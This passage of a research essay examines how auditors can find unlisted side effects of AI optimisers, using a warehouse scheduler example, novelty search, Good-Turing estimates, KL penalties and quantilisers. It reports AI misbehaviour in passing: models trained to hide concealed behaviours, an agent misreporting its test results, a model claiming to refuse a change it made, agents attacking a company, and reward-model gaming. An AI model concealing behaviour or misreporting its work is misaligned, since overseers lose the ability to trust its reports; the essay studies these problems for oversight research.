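An AI auditor built on the same model as the optimiser may overlook the same things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how much more often language models make the same mistakes than their accuracy alone would predict. It found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. The tests used questions with known answers, so they don't directly measure whether models forget the same variables, but the results make it unsafe to assume that two models will forget different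 ones.

Adding auditors helps only with the errors they don't share. Suppose each auditor overlooks 20% of the variables that people care about. If ten auditors do so independently, the chance that all ten overlook a given variable is 0.2^10, about one in ten million. But if half of each auditor's misses come from a shared blind spot covering 10% of the variables, the chance that all ten overlook a given variable is about 10%, and a hundred auditors would do no better.

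Mixing models from different companies should therefore help. The two auditors in Slater and colleagues' study differed greatly, which suggests that current models look for different things. But all of them learned largely from human writing, and may overlook what it leaves out.

When the auditor is weaker than the system, its chance of success depends heavily on the task. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a contest and rates both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. It considers chains in which each trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. For a gap of 400 Elo points, it estimates that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one about finding backdoors in code.

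These games are harder than auditing an honest scheduler because the opponent tries to win. But they are easier in another way, because their rules settle who won. The overseer in the code game also knows to look for a backdoor, whereas the scheduler's auditor doesn't know what to look for. The estimates are therefore more relevant to concealment than to omission, and they don't show how quickly an auditor's ability to think of new variables falls behind.

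### Asking the optimiser to predict its side effects

The system that made the plan may be the best source of information about what the plan will do. A company could ask it to list everything the plan would change and everything that could go wrong within a year, and the answer wouldn't depend on the auditor's imagination.

Some systems do have information of this kind. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models often revealed their hidden behaviours when asked directly. One of Jitskit's stores discarded new data in rare circumstances, and the coding agent had written in a comment that this "should be extremely rare". The agent had identified the danger and judged it acceptable, so an auditor might have received a useful answer by asking it to list such judgements.

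Other evidence is less encouraging. One agent in SWE-Marathon ran its own tests, counted 34,212 passes and no failures, and confidently submitted its work. The submission failed the official tests, which included cases that the agent's own tests had wrongly accepted. Khurdi also found, with the Llama models, that a system can report refusing to make a change that it actually made.

The original warehouse scheduler couldn't answer the question, because nothing in its training required it to represent wear on a conveyor. A language model in the same job could answer, but its answer might come from general knowledge about warehouses instead of from whatever produced the plan. In that case, the answer would be no better than one from a separate auditor with the same knowledge.

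The company can check some of these predictions by asking the system to forecast a range for every recorded quantity before a test, then investigating any quantity that falls outside its range. If maintenance is going to drop from eight hours a week to zero, a forecast of the drop would itself be a warning, and comparing a forecast of eight hours with the calendar would reveal the error. Nobody needs to suspect maintenance beforehand, but maintenance hours have to be among the recorded quantities, and effects that take longer than the test remain unchecked.

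How the company uses the answers affects how honest later answers will be. If the company penalises the system in training for predicting side effects, the system can avoid the penalty either by making better plans or by predicting fewer of their side effects. AuditBench shows that the second is possible, because penalising confessions made the models confess less without removing the behaviour. It is safer to reward forecasts only for their accuracy, and to use a predicted side effect as a reason to change the objective or reject the plan.

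## Can open-ended exploration find side effects without a list?

An auditor can't score a search by how close it gets to a side effect nobody has thought of. *Open-ended exploration* instead rewards the search for finding kinds of behaviour unlike any it has already recorded. The search might eventually produce a warehouse plan without maintenance, even though nobody told it to look for one.

Many automated audits still search for failures specified in advance. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. The auditor first had to state an objective, such as a French prompt with an English answer, so the method works only if somebody thinks of the failure first. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026)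 reproduced the incident and reported that standard alignment tests did not measure most of the behaviours involved.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) developed novelty search because an objective can mislead the search that follows it. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and you have to push them together to escape. Novelty search ignores the objective and rewards only behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. In simulations of a robot in a maze and of a two-legged walker, it did better than a search that pursued the objective directly.

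The search generates a policy, runs it and summarises what happened in a few numbers, called a *behaviour descriptor*. It then compares the descriptor with an archive of earlier ones. Policies with unusual descriptors become the starting point for the next round of small changes. The novelty score, as *NOVELEAT* writes it out, is the average distance to the k nearest behaviours in the archive:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ1) + … + dist(x, μk)].

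Suppose k is 3 and we measure shipping in hundreds of parcels an hour. The archive contains four warehouse plans, two that ship 10 and two that ship 11, all with eight hours of maintenance. The search now tries two new plans that both ship 11, one with eight hours of maintenance and one with none. If the descriptor contains only parcels, both new plans score (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33. If it also contains maintenance hours, the plan without maintenance scores about 8.0 while the other still scores 0.33. The search would then keep the plan without maintenance and explore variations of it.

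Lehman and Stanley argue that open-ended search is feasible because many policies lead to the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours than policies. Simple behaviours are also limited in number, so once the search has found them, it has to move on to more complex ones.

A second algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for behaviour that is both varied and high-scoring. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) divides the space of descriptors into cells, like squares on a map. For a robot, the axes might be height and weight, and the score might be speed. The algorithm works as follows.

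1. Generate some policies at random.
2. Run each one and record its score and its descriptor.
3. Put each policy in the cell that matches its descriptor. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
4. Pick a filled cell at random, make a small change to its policy and run the new version.
5. Put the new version in its own cell if that cell is empty or contains a policy with a lower score.
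6. Repeat from step 4 until the budget runs out.

The result is a map of the best policy found for every combination of features. An auditor could use the proxy objective as the score. In the earlier example with three attributes, a map with maintenance as its axis would then show the best proxy score rising as maintenance falls. The auditor could see from this that a stronger optimiser would reduce maintenance, without having to build one.

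Some cells may stay empty. According to Mouret and Clune, this could be because no policy with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. An auditor usually can't tell which reason applies.

### The descriptors are another list

Both algorithms need somebody to choose the descriptors. The warehouse company would have chosen parcels and accuracy, since those were the quantities it was thinking about, and every plan without maintenance would have landed in the same cell as an ordinary plan with equal output. The auditor no longer has to name the harmful outcome, but still has to name the dimension along which it would show up. The choice of units matters too, because measuring maintenance in minutes instead of hours in the novelty example would make its differences sixty times larger.

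Putting every variable on the map doesn't work either. Twenty variables with five levels each give about 95 trillion cells (5^20). Mouret and Clune note that novelty search also works poorly when the space of behaviours is very large. With thousands of variables, nearly every plan differs from the others in some respect, so novelty stops being informative.

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested reward models that score each step of a piece of reasoning. They took correct solutions to maths problems and used MAP-Elites to look for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the score. Their map had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes.

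For one reward model, Shihab and Afrin found 44 such edits when the overall score was the average over all steps. The largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. The edits worked by padding the solution with confident "verification" steps. If a solution has four steps that average 0.6 and an edit adds four that average 0.9, the average rises to 0.75, even though the answer is now wrong. When they used the lowest step score instead, they found only one such edit.

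This is a useful discovery about a real proxy, but padding was one of the five kinds of edit that Shihab and Afrin had put in the grid themselves. The search showed which of the five did damage, and how much, but it could not add a sixth. They acknowledge that new kinds of edit may lie outside the grid. Training the model to resist the edits they had found made it more robust, but they attribute the improvement to the training itself rather than to the diversity of the edits.

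They also prove that an auditor can't infer how severe the worst remaining cell is from the share of the map covered. In a test with 576 artificial cells of known severity, they searched the map and set the severity of every cell they reached to nearly zero. With 96% of cells covered, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity. Between 55% and 82% coverage, the worst remaining cell didn't change. Covering more cells reduces the average severity, but an auditor worried about extremes needs to know the maximum.

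Bounding the maximum severity requires information about the distance between cases. Suppose severity can change by at most L per unit of distance, every possible case lies within distance r of one the auditor has checked, and no checked case has severity above ε. The worst severity is then at most ε + L × r. But in a warehouse, nobody knows L, and a measure of distance that ignores maintenance would put the harmful plan right next to a harmless one.

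Larger projects also rely on chosen categories. *OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 75 combinations of agent and model with more than 10,000 scenarios whose environments evolved during testing, but the rules defining unsafe behaviour stayed fixed and the search sorted its results by chosen descriptors. Exploration also doesn't always cover more of a given map than a targeted search. In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), MAP-Elites filled slightly more cells than the best targeted method on one language model. On another, it filled far fewer but found twice as many cells with serious failures.

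### Learned descriptors

Software can also group behaviours by similarity, so nobody has to choose the axes. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts test prompts into "species" by comparing their text. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies how a language model's behaviour changes after training. It compares the changes on a sample of real user prompts with individual training examples, and groups those that look alike. The groups included changes in formatting, longer answers and the influence of contaminated training data. Nobody had specified these beforehand, but people still had to review the groups and decide which were problems.

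*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model and gives plain-language hypotheses about how they differ. For example, it hypothesises that one version leaves blanks where words should be, restates the question instead of answering it, and gets more years wrong. An auditor who planned only to check whether the intervention achieved its purpose might not have tested for any of these.

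Other methods extend the list as they go. In *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), a model that encounters an unfamiliar type of error in a conversation writes a definition for it and adds it to the known types. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a model to sort the failures of computer-using agents into categories after the runs, although it starts from a fixed definition of unintended behaviour.

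These methods partly answer the objection because they can produce categories nobody had in mind. They still depend on what the data contain and how the software measures similarity. If the software compares the text of two warehouse calendars, a plan that replaces "maintenance" with "outbound parcels" in eight of several hundred slots will look almost identical to the original. If the data contain only parcels and accuracy, no grouping can separate the two plans.

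### Letting a model judge what is new

Another reply is to replace the fixed set of axes with a language model's judgement of whether a behaviour is interestingly different. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built such a system. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist sees a random sample of the tasks found so far and proposes a new kind of task as a short program, with instructions and a scoring rule. The system looks up the most similar earlier tasks, and the scientist discards the proposal unless it is interestingly new compared with them. The subject attempts each task that is kept several times, and the system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

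With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents per task. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of a sample of these tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly matched the reviewers' scores, but they were slightly too generous and matched less well on very difficult tasks.

Some of the failures were surprising at the time. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but made mistakes on three arithmetic operations in a row. It also did not replace the word "dog" with "cat" when the same prompt asked it to reverse the sentence and capitalise each word. A benchmark author would probably not have thought to combine these steps, though anybody could see that the answer was wrong.

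The results depended heavily on the scientist model. When Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist instead of GPT-4o, they got 46 groups containing 2,873 new tasks, some of them unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. They recommend using several scientist models together, and using the system to supplement, not replace, existing safety tests.

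The system's main limitation for finding side effects is that it scores each task by whether the subject completes it. If the subject were asked to plan the warehouse and shipped every parcel by using up the maintenance hours, the system would record a capability. The experiments also covered only single text answers, with no tools and no environment for the subject to damage. A version for side effects would have to judge the novelty of everything a run changed, and the scientist would need to see those changes.

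Newer models may be better at judging novelty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5, with access to web search, to reject research ideas that weren't surprising enough. The winning ideas were considerably more novel than those from an unfiltered search and scored at least as well. But these were ideas for training methods, whereas an AI auditor would have to recognise novelty in the behaviour it observes.

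*ExplorationBench* (2026) tested how thoroughly ten leading systems explore. It gave them an invented programming language with 31 facts to discover and an invented logic with 24, so the researchers knew what each system had missed. On the programming language, the best attempt reached 89.0% accuracy after four rounds of experiments. Systems given the same number of turns but no feedback from the environment reached 0.5% to 11.0%. This suggests that an auditor should run the optimiser and observe what happens instead of only reasoning about it. However, exploration was unreliable, and systems didn't always use what they had found. On the logic, telling a system the rules gave better results than any system achieved by exploring.

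### Ranking every logged variable

An auditor can start without descriptors or judgements of novelty by recording everything and looking for whatever changed most. This is like comparing the whole state before and after a run, except that it needs no list of permitted changes and it measures how large each change is. The procedure for the warehouse might be as follows.

1. Choose a *base policy*, a familiar and trusted way of acting. Here it is last year's method of planning.
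2. Run the base policy many times in a sandbox, an isolated simulation of the warehouse, and record the normal average and spread of every available variable.
3. Run the optimiser in the same sandbox at rising strength, for example with ten times more search at each stage.
4. Divide each variable's distance from its normal average by its normal spread, and rank the variables by the result.

Suppose the auditor gets the following results for four of the variables.

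| Variable | Normal average and spread | Weak | Medium | Strong | Distance at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels from printer B | 50% ± 1% | 55% | 70% | 95% | 45 |
| Conveyor starts per day | 40 ± 2 | 46 | 60 | 90 | 25 |
| Maintenance hours per week | 8 ± 0.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Packers' longest stretch without a break, in minutes | 110 ± 20 | 120 | 130 | 170 | 3 |

An auditor who never suspected the loss of maintenance can now see it. But the ranking reflects how unusual a change is, not how much it matters. The harmless change of printer comes first because the old method split the labels very evenly. The packers' breaks come last because their length always varied a lot, though working almost three hours without one may be the most urgent problem in the table.

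Some variables will also be flagged by chance. If the variables follow a normal distribution, a 1% false-alarm rate means flagging everything more than about 2.6 standard deviations from normal. With 10,000 variables, this flags about 100 that have not changed. If the optimiser has changed 20 others and the test flags them all, five out of six flags are false. Retesting the flagged variables with fresh runs would leave only about one of the 100 false flags, as long as the two tests are independent. It would also lose some real effects, since an effect that each test catches 90% of the time passes both only 81% of the time.

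Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how serious this problem is when language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour. They asked AI investigators, including one based on the work of Sheshadri and colleagues, to find out, for example, when an image model draws cats of one colour too often. They then tried to replicate each claimed pattern with 100 new queries. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are wrong, ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%.

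They reduced the false discovery rate with a procedure that measures evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler. For each variable, the gambler starts with $1 and bets that the variable has changed, on terms that give no expected profit if it hasn't. The procedure ranks the variables by winnings and keeps the top k if the kth has won at least K/(kα), where K is the number of variables and α is the acceptable false discovery rate. With 10,000 variables, 20 findings and a limit of 10%, the 20th variable needs winnings of $5,000. The procedure guarantees this limit even if the variables are related to one another, as they are in a warehouse. On average, the correction brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target but also removed 36% of the true discoveries. Madras and colleagues then developed a more flexible version that recovers some of the lost discoveries.

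Statistics can only remove changes that did not really happen. The printer, the conveyor starts and the maintenance hours all did change, and a powerful optimiser may change thousands of variables, most of them harmlessly. Someone has to decide which changes matter. Reviewing 100 variables at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, which is feasible for a company before a major release, but reviewing several thousand would take months. A language model could do the first sorting, but it would then be making the kind of judgement about what matters that was left for later when the variables were ranked.

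Testing the optimiser at increasing strengths helps separate real side effects from false alarms. Maintenance falls from 7.5 hours to 4 and then to 0, which suggests that the optimiser gains something by reducing it, since a random false alarm is unlikely to keep moving in one direction. The auditor could therefore prioritise variables that move further at every stage and ask what the optimiser gains from changing each one. This would still miss abrupt changes, such as those Pan and colleagues found in larger networks, if they happen beyond the greatest strength tested.

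The ranking also depends on how the software stores the data. If the log contains only what is in each calendar slot, "maintenance hours per week" isn't a variable until someone thinks to add up the slots.

### How much remains unfound?

An auditor who has found many kinds of side effect will want to know how many are left. Statisticians have a simple estimate for a closely related question, which is how likely the next observation is to be of a kind not seen before. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

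chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ f1/n,

where n is the number of runs and f1 is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 500 runs include 12 kinds of effect seen exactly once, the estimate is 12/500, or 2.4%.

To see why this works, suppose each run shows one kind of effect. If any one of the 500 runs had come last, its effect would have been new only if none of the other 499 showed the same kind, which is true of 12 runs. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have yet to see. *STADS* applies it to software testing, where the "species" are kinds of program behaviour, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to project the remaining risk if testing continues. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends it to situations that a machine-learning system has seen too rarely to handle reliably.

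If the estimate of 2.4% per run is correct and the runs are independent, there is about a 91% chance (1 − 0.976^100) that at least one of the next 100 runs will show a kind of side effect missing from the first 500.

The estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n).

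For 500 runs and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is about 23 percentage points, so the auditor can guarantee only that the true chance is below roughly 25%. The actual error will often be much smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of 2.4 points would take about 45,000 runs.

Auditors who keep checking the estimate and stop as soon as it looks good are more likely to stop after a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The developer chooses an acceptable chance of a new failure and a confidence level, then tests until the bound falls below that chance. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than one based on the Good–Turing estimate. The paper also proves that the true chance of a new failure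 never rises as testing continues and approaches zero, provided that the system and its uses stay the same and the set of possible outputs is countable.

All these methods require someone to decide what counts as a failure and when two failures are of the same kind. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. This choice can change the estimate completely. It drops from 2.4% to zero if the auditor decides that the 12 effects seen once are six kinds seen twice, and rises to 100% if the auditor treats every run as its own kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem. It groups sentences by wording, so paraphrases count as separate kinds and the remaining novelty looks larger than it is.

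An unlisted variable causes a more basic error. If nobody measures maintenance, its loss adds nothing to f1, so the estimate can approach zero even while the scheduler removes every maintenance slot. The estimate therefore covers only effects that the auditor has not yet seen but would recognise.

The calculation also fails when the deployed optimiser is stronger than the one the auditor tested, because it treats the next run as another draw from the same distribution. If only the deployed scheduler can edit the calendar, the loss of maintenance may go from never happening to happening in every run. Li and colleagues can adjust for a known difference between the tasks used in testing and those in deployment, but not for an unknown change in the system itself.

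Testing at increasing optimiser strength would at least show how large this error has been so far. The auditor could make a Good–Turing estimate at one strength, then count how many runs at the next strength show kinds of effect missing from the earlier runs. If the estimate was 2.4% and 15% of the stronger optimiser's runs show new kinds, the estimate was about six times too low. Repeating this at each stage would show whether the estimates are becoming less reliable, but the auditor still couldn't check the step from the strongest tested optimiser to the deployed one.

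Finally, the estimate measures how often new effects occur, not how bad they are. The missing 2.4% could be misprinted labels, or could include a fire in a neglected conveyor. Multiplying the probability by the average severity of the effects already found would assume that the missing ones are similarly severe, but the rare ones may be much worse. However severe it is, an effect that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in 500.

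## Can the system be made to optimise less hard?

A developer who can't list everything a system might damage can limit how far the system departs from a familiar way of acting. The warehouse's old planners left some hours free, though they may never have written down why. A scheduler that stays close to their plans will mostly leave those hours free too, even if nobody at the company thinks about maintenance. The old plans serve as the base policy, but a scheduler that only copies them will ship no more parcels than the planners did.

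### Penalising departure from the base policy

The usual method subtracts a penalty from the proxy score. If π is the system's policy and π0 the base policy, training maximises

λ × E[proxy score] − D(π ‖ π0).

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two policies' probability distributions over actions. The number λ sets how hard the system optimises. Developers commonly use such a penalty when they train a language model on human ratings, and the base policy is the model before that training.

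The policy that maximises this expression multiplies the base probability of each plan by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the old planners dropped maintenance in one plan out of 1,000, and such plans score two points more than the rest. The scheduler then drops maintenance in 0.7% of its plans when λ is 1, 29% when λ is 3, and 96% when λ is 5. If the old planners never dropped maintenance, the scheduler never will at any λ, but it will also never produce a good plan that they didn't consider.

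The penalty is a weak check on rare plans. Raising a plan's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred makes it 10,000 times as likely, yet adds only about 0.08 to the divergence. Dropping the worse half of the old plans adds 0.69. A scheduler can therefore make a very rare plan much more likely and incur a smaller penalty than it would for a modest, general improvement.

Familiar actions can also add up to an unfamiliar result. Putting parcels into any one slot is ordinary, and only the whole calendar shows that no slot is left for the technicians. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Laidlaw and colleagues showed in 2024 that penalising differences between actions can be ineffective. They proposed penalising differences in how often the two policies reach each state of the world. A warehouse with no maintenance for a month would then count as a departure, if the description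 of the state includes the calendar.

### How hard is hard enough?

The bound on information in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* applies to a fully capable system, but the paper's Theorem 3 considers systems that optimise less hard. It shows that for any amount of information about the true objective, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount, combined with some λ above zero, lets the system do better on average than the best policy a designer could choose with no information. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". It requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, so that choosing among them can help.

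The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small fraction η, plus random noise. A small η keeps the information below the limit. When λ is zero, the system follows the base policy, which here picks at random among the best uninformed policies. As λ rises from zero, true value at first increases at a rate of η times the expected variance in true value among those policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ helps.

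A developer can't use the theorem to work out which λ to use or how much the system will gain. The theorem also assumes an unusually favourable proxy, whose noise is unrelated to what people want. The scheduler's proxy has a consistent bias, because it gives higher scores to plans that take hours away from maintenance. In the earlier example with three attributes, gentle optimisation helped when the warehouse started with too much maintenance, at (2, 2, 8). If it had started at (4, 4, 4), every step would have made the company worse off.

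A company that looks for the right strength by raising λ in stages until results get worse would have to measure something other than parcels and accuracy, because both improve at every stage. An auditor who doesn't know which variables to check will have the same trouble choosing λ. Marklund and colleagues mention another way to limit optimisation, early stopping, in which the developer ends training before the system has learned too much about its environment. The developer would still have to work out when to stop.

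### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

Even a very small permitted divergence from the base policy can be too much. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies reach arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily little divergence. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and true value has a light tail, these policies achieve no more true value than the base policy.

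For example, suppose the proxy's error under the base policy follows the Pareto distribution used earlier, in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x². The average error is then 2. Now suppose the system produces huge errors more often but otherwise behaves as before.

| Size of errors made more common | Old frequency | New frequency | New average error | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.08 |
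| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 |

Both policies raise the average error elevenfold, but the second incurs almost no penalty because it behaves like the base policy in 99,999 out of 100,000 runs. An auditor who tried 500 runs would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing it behave differently.

The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence, in which case true value may rise too. They worry more about developers capping the divergence at a fixed value. Once the score is large, a system under such a cap can raise it further by trading quality in its ordinary answers for more extreme rare errors.

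The penalty works better when the tails are light, because a limit on divergence then also limits the average score. If the error is also independent of true value, weakening the penalty can raise true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that would score unusually high on one of the reward models mentioned earlier, which appeared light-tailed. A chatbot that produced the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of its answers would diverge from its normal behaviour by 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so the penalty would outweigh the gain.

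However, earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that true performance starts to fall once a language model diverges too far from its base. Light-tailed errors would not cause this if they were independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on true value, for example because text with a very high error also tends to have features that people dislike.

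A developer can remove the heavy tail by capping the score. This is harmless in some video games, but Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a stock-trading system's rewards would mean it was penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the penalty on actions with one on states, but this doesn't solve the problem either, because the proof also applies to that version.

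### Quantilisers

A *quantiliser* limits how much more common any action can become. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper whose abstract appears in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her example is a system that has to make money on the stock market but whose objective doesn't cover whether it causes a crash.

The quantiliser ranks the base policy's actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, with the same relative frequencies as in the base policy. If several actions tie at the cut-off, Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base frequencies. The quantiliser imitates the base policy when q is 1, and as q approaches zero, it always picks the highest-scoring action that the base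 policy ever takes.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as common as it was. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and hidden costs are never negative, then

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy.

Suppose one old plan in 1,000 drops maintenance, at a cost of 1, so the base cost is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 0.1. In the warehouse it would probably reach that limit, because the plan without maintenance ships more parcels and so is likely to be among the ten plans in the top 1%. If dropping maintenance had no effect on the score, the expected cost would stay at 0.001.

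The next table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and shows what the company gains by choosing a smaller q.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above the old plans | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |

Each step down raises the limit on harm tenfold but adds less to the score than the step before. A mild quantiliser is therefore a good compromise if scores behave like this.

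The bound applies to any kind of hidden harm, so no one has to list the variables to check. The company does have to know that the old planning method causes little harm on average, which it can learn from experience. Suppose 60 warehouses have each used that method for 50 weeks without a serious failure of any kind. If the true rate were one failure per 1,000 warehouse-weeks, the chance of seeing none in those 3,000 would be about 5%. This use also tested the plans under conditions that no auditor had to think of.

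Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee holds. It depends on the proxy leaving out mainly costs. If plans can also have hidden benefits of up to c, the limit on the loss rises from k/q to

k/q + ((1 − q)/q) × c,

where k is the average hidden cost under the base policy. With k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and c = 0.01, the limit is 1.09 instead of 0.1. The reason is that hidden benefits in some plans can cancel hidden costs in others, so the old plans look harmless on average, and the quantiliser might select only the costly ones. If hidden benefits have no limit, the guarantee disappears.

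Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so a system that maximised it fell over. The quantilisers learned from 3,835 human-made demonstrations, and the one with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation on true reward. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. In all three tasks, they beat the systems that maximised the proxy.

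Of the three tasks, the guarantee applied only to pinball, yet the quantilisers did best at hopping. Carey notes that the theory assumes exact sampling from the chosen fraction, while a trained network only approximates it from limited examples. For example, the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations is only 38.

### What happens when the choice repeats

The scheduler makes a new plan every week, and the limit applies to each plan separately. If every week carries a 10% chance of a serious failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 50 weeks is 99.5%.

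The company could instead apply the quantiliser to whole years of plans. The old method has about a 4.9% chance of at least one bad week over 50 weeks. To keep the scheduler's chance below 10%, q has to be about 0.49, so the scheduler would choose at random from the better half of all possible year-long plans. This is safer but gives up most of the improvement.

The limit weakens fastest when damage requires several bad choices in a row. Suppose one week without maintenance does no harm, but three consecutive weeks ruin the conveyors. If the old method has a 0.001 chance of skipping maintenance each week, independently of other weeks, the chance that it skips any given three weeks in a row is one in a billion (0.001³). A weekly quantiliser with q = 0.01 can raise this to one in 1,000 (0.1³), a millionfold increase. The 3,000 weeks of experience would provide almost no evidence about this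 danger, because they probably contain no such run.

The guarantee also requires a trustworthy base policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where trusted distributions come from. The obvious source is a model that copies people, but one that predicted the old planners almost perfectly might give nearly all its probability to the one plan they would have made, leaving the quantiliser almost no alternatives. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would be plans that no person would ever make, produced by the model's own errors.

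Developers also have to choose q themselves. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilising agents that take the cut-off as given, and leaves open when an agent could adjust it from experience.

### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that avoids doing things for the first time if they might be terrible. The agent uses many *world models*, hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. At each step, it does the following:

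1. It updates the probability of every world model using everything it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total probability.
3. For every possible policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
4. It picks the policy for which this worst case is best.
5. It estimates how well a trusted *mentor*, such as a human planner, would do from here. If this is better than its own worst case by more than a randomly drawn margin, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action.

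Suppose the scheduler gives 90% probability to a model in which the free hours are useless, 8% to one in which removing them ruins the conveyors, and 2% to other models. Keeping the hours earns 0.6 in each of the first two models. Removing them earns 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second. With β = 0.95, the scheduler considers both models and keeps the hours, because a worst case of 0.6 beats a worst case of 0. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and removes them.

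Nobody has to think of ruined conveyors in advance, because the agent starts with every world model that a computer could run within some limit on time and memory. For every event that has never happened, one of these models matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience can't rule that model out before the event happens, because until then its predictions are the same as a true model's. As long as the agent considers that model, the worst-case reward for causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

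Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent ever being the first to cause a given event is at most

(1 − β) / (p × r).

Here p is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true world model, and r is the probability of the matching disaster model relative to that of the true model. The designers don't have to describe the event or even recognise it when it happens, as long as some program within the limit could identify it from the record of actions and observations.

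The bound requires β to be very close to 1 when the agent starts with little knowledge. If p is one in a million and r is one in a hundred, keeping the chance below 1% requires β = 0.9999999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act first for a long time while the agent learns. If this raised p to one half, β = 0.99995 would be enough.

In the long run, the agent also does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can even do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one earns twice as much as the other, the agent eventually chooses the better one more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But these results set no limit on how long the agent takes to reach this performance.

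In practice nobody can build this agent for a complicated environment, because it would have to update and compare an enormous number of world models. Cohen and Hutter give no tractable algorithm for a powerful version and hope that approximations will keep some of its properties. The guarantee also covers only events without a precedent. If the old planners once skipped maintenance for a week at Christmas, the guarantee no longer covers skipping it for a week, though it would still cover skipping it for a month.

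### Impact penalties

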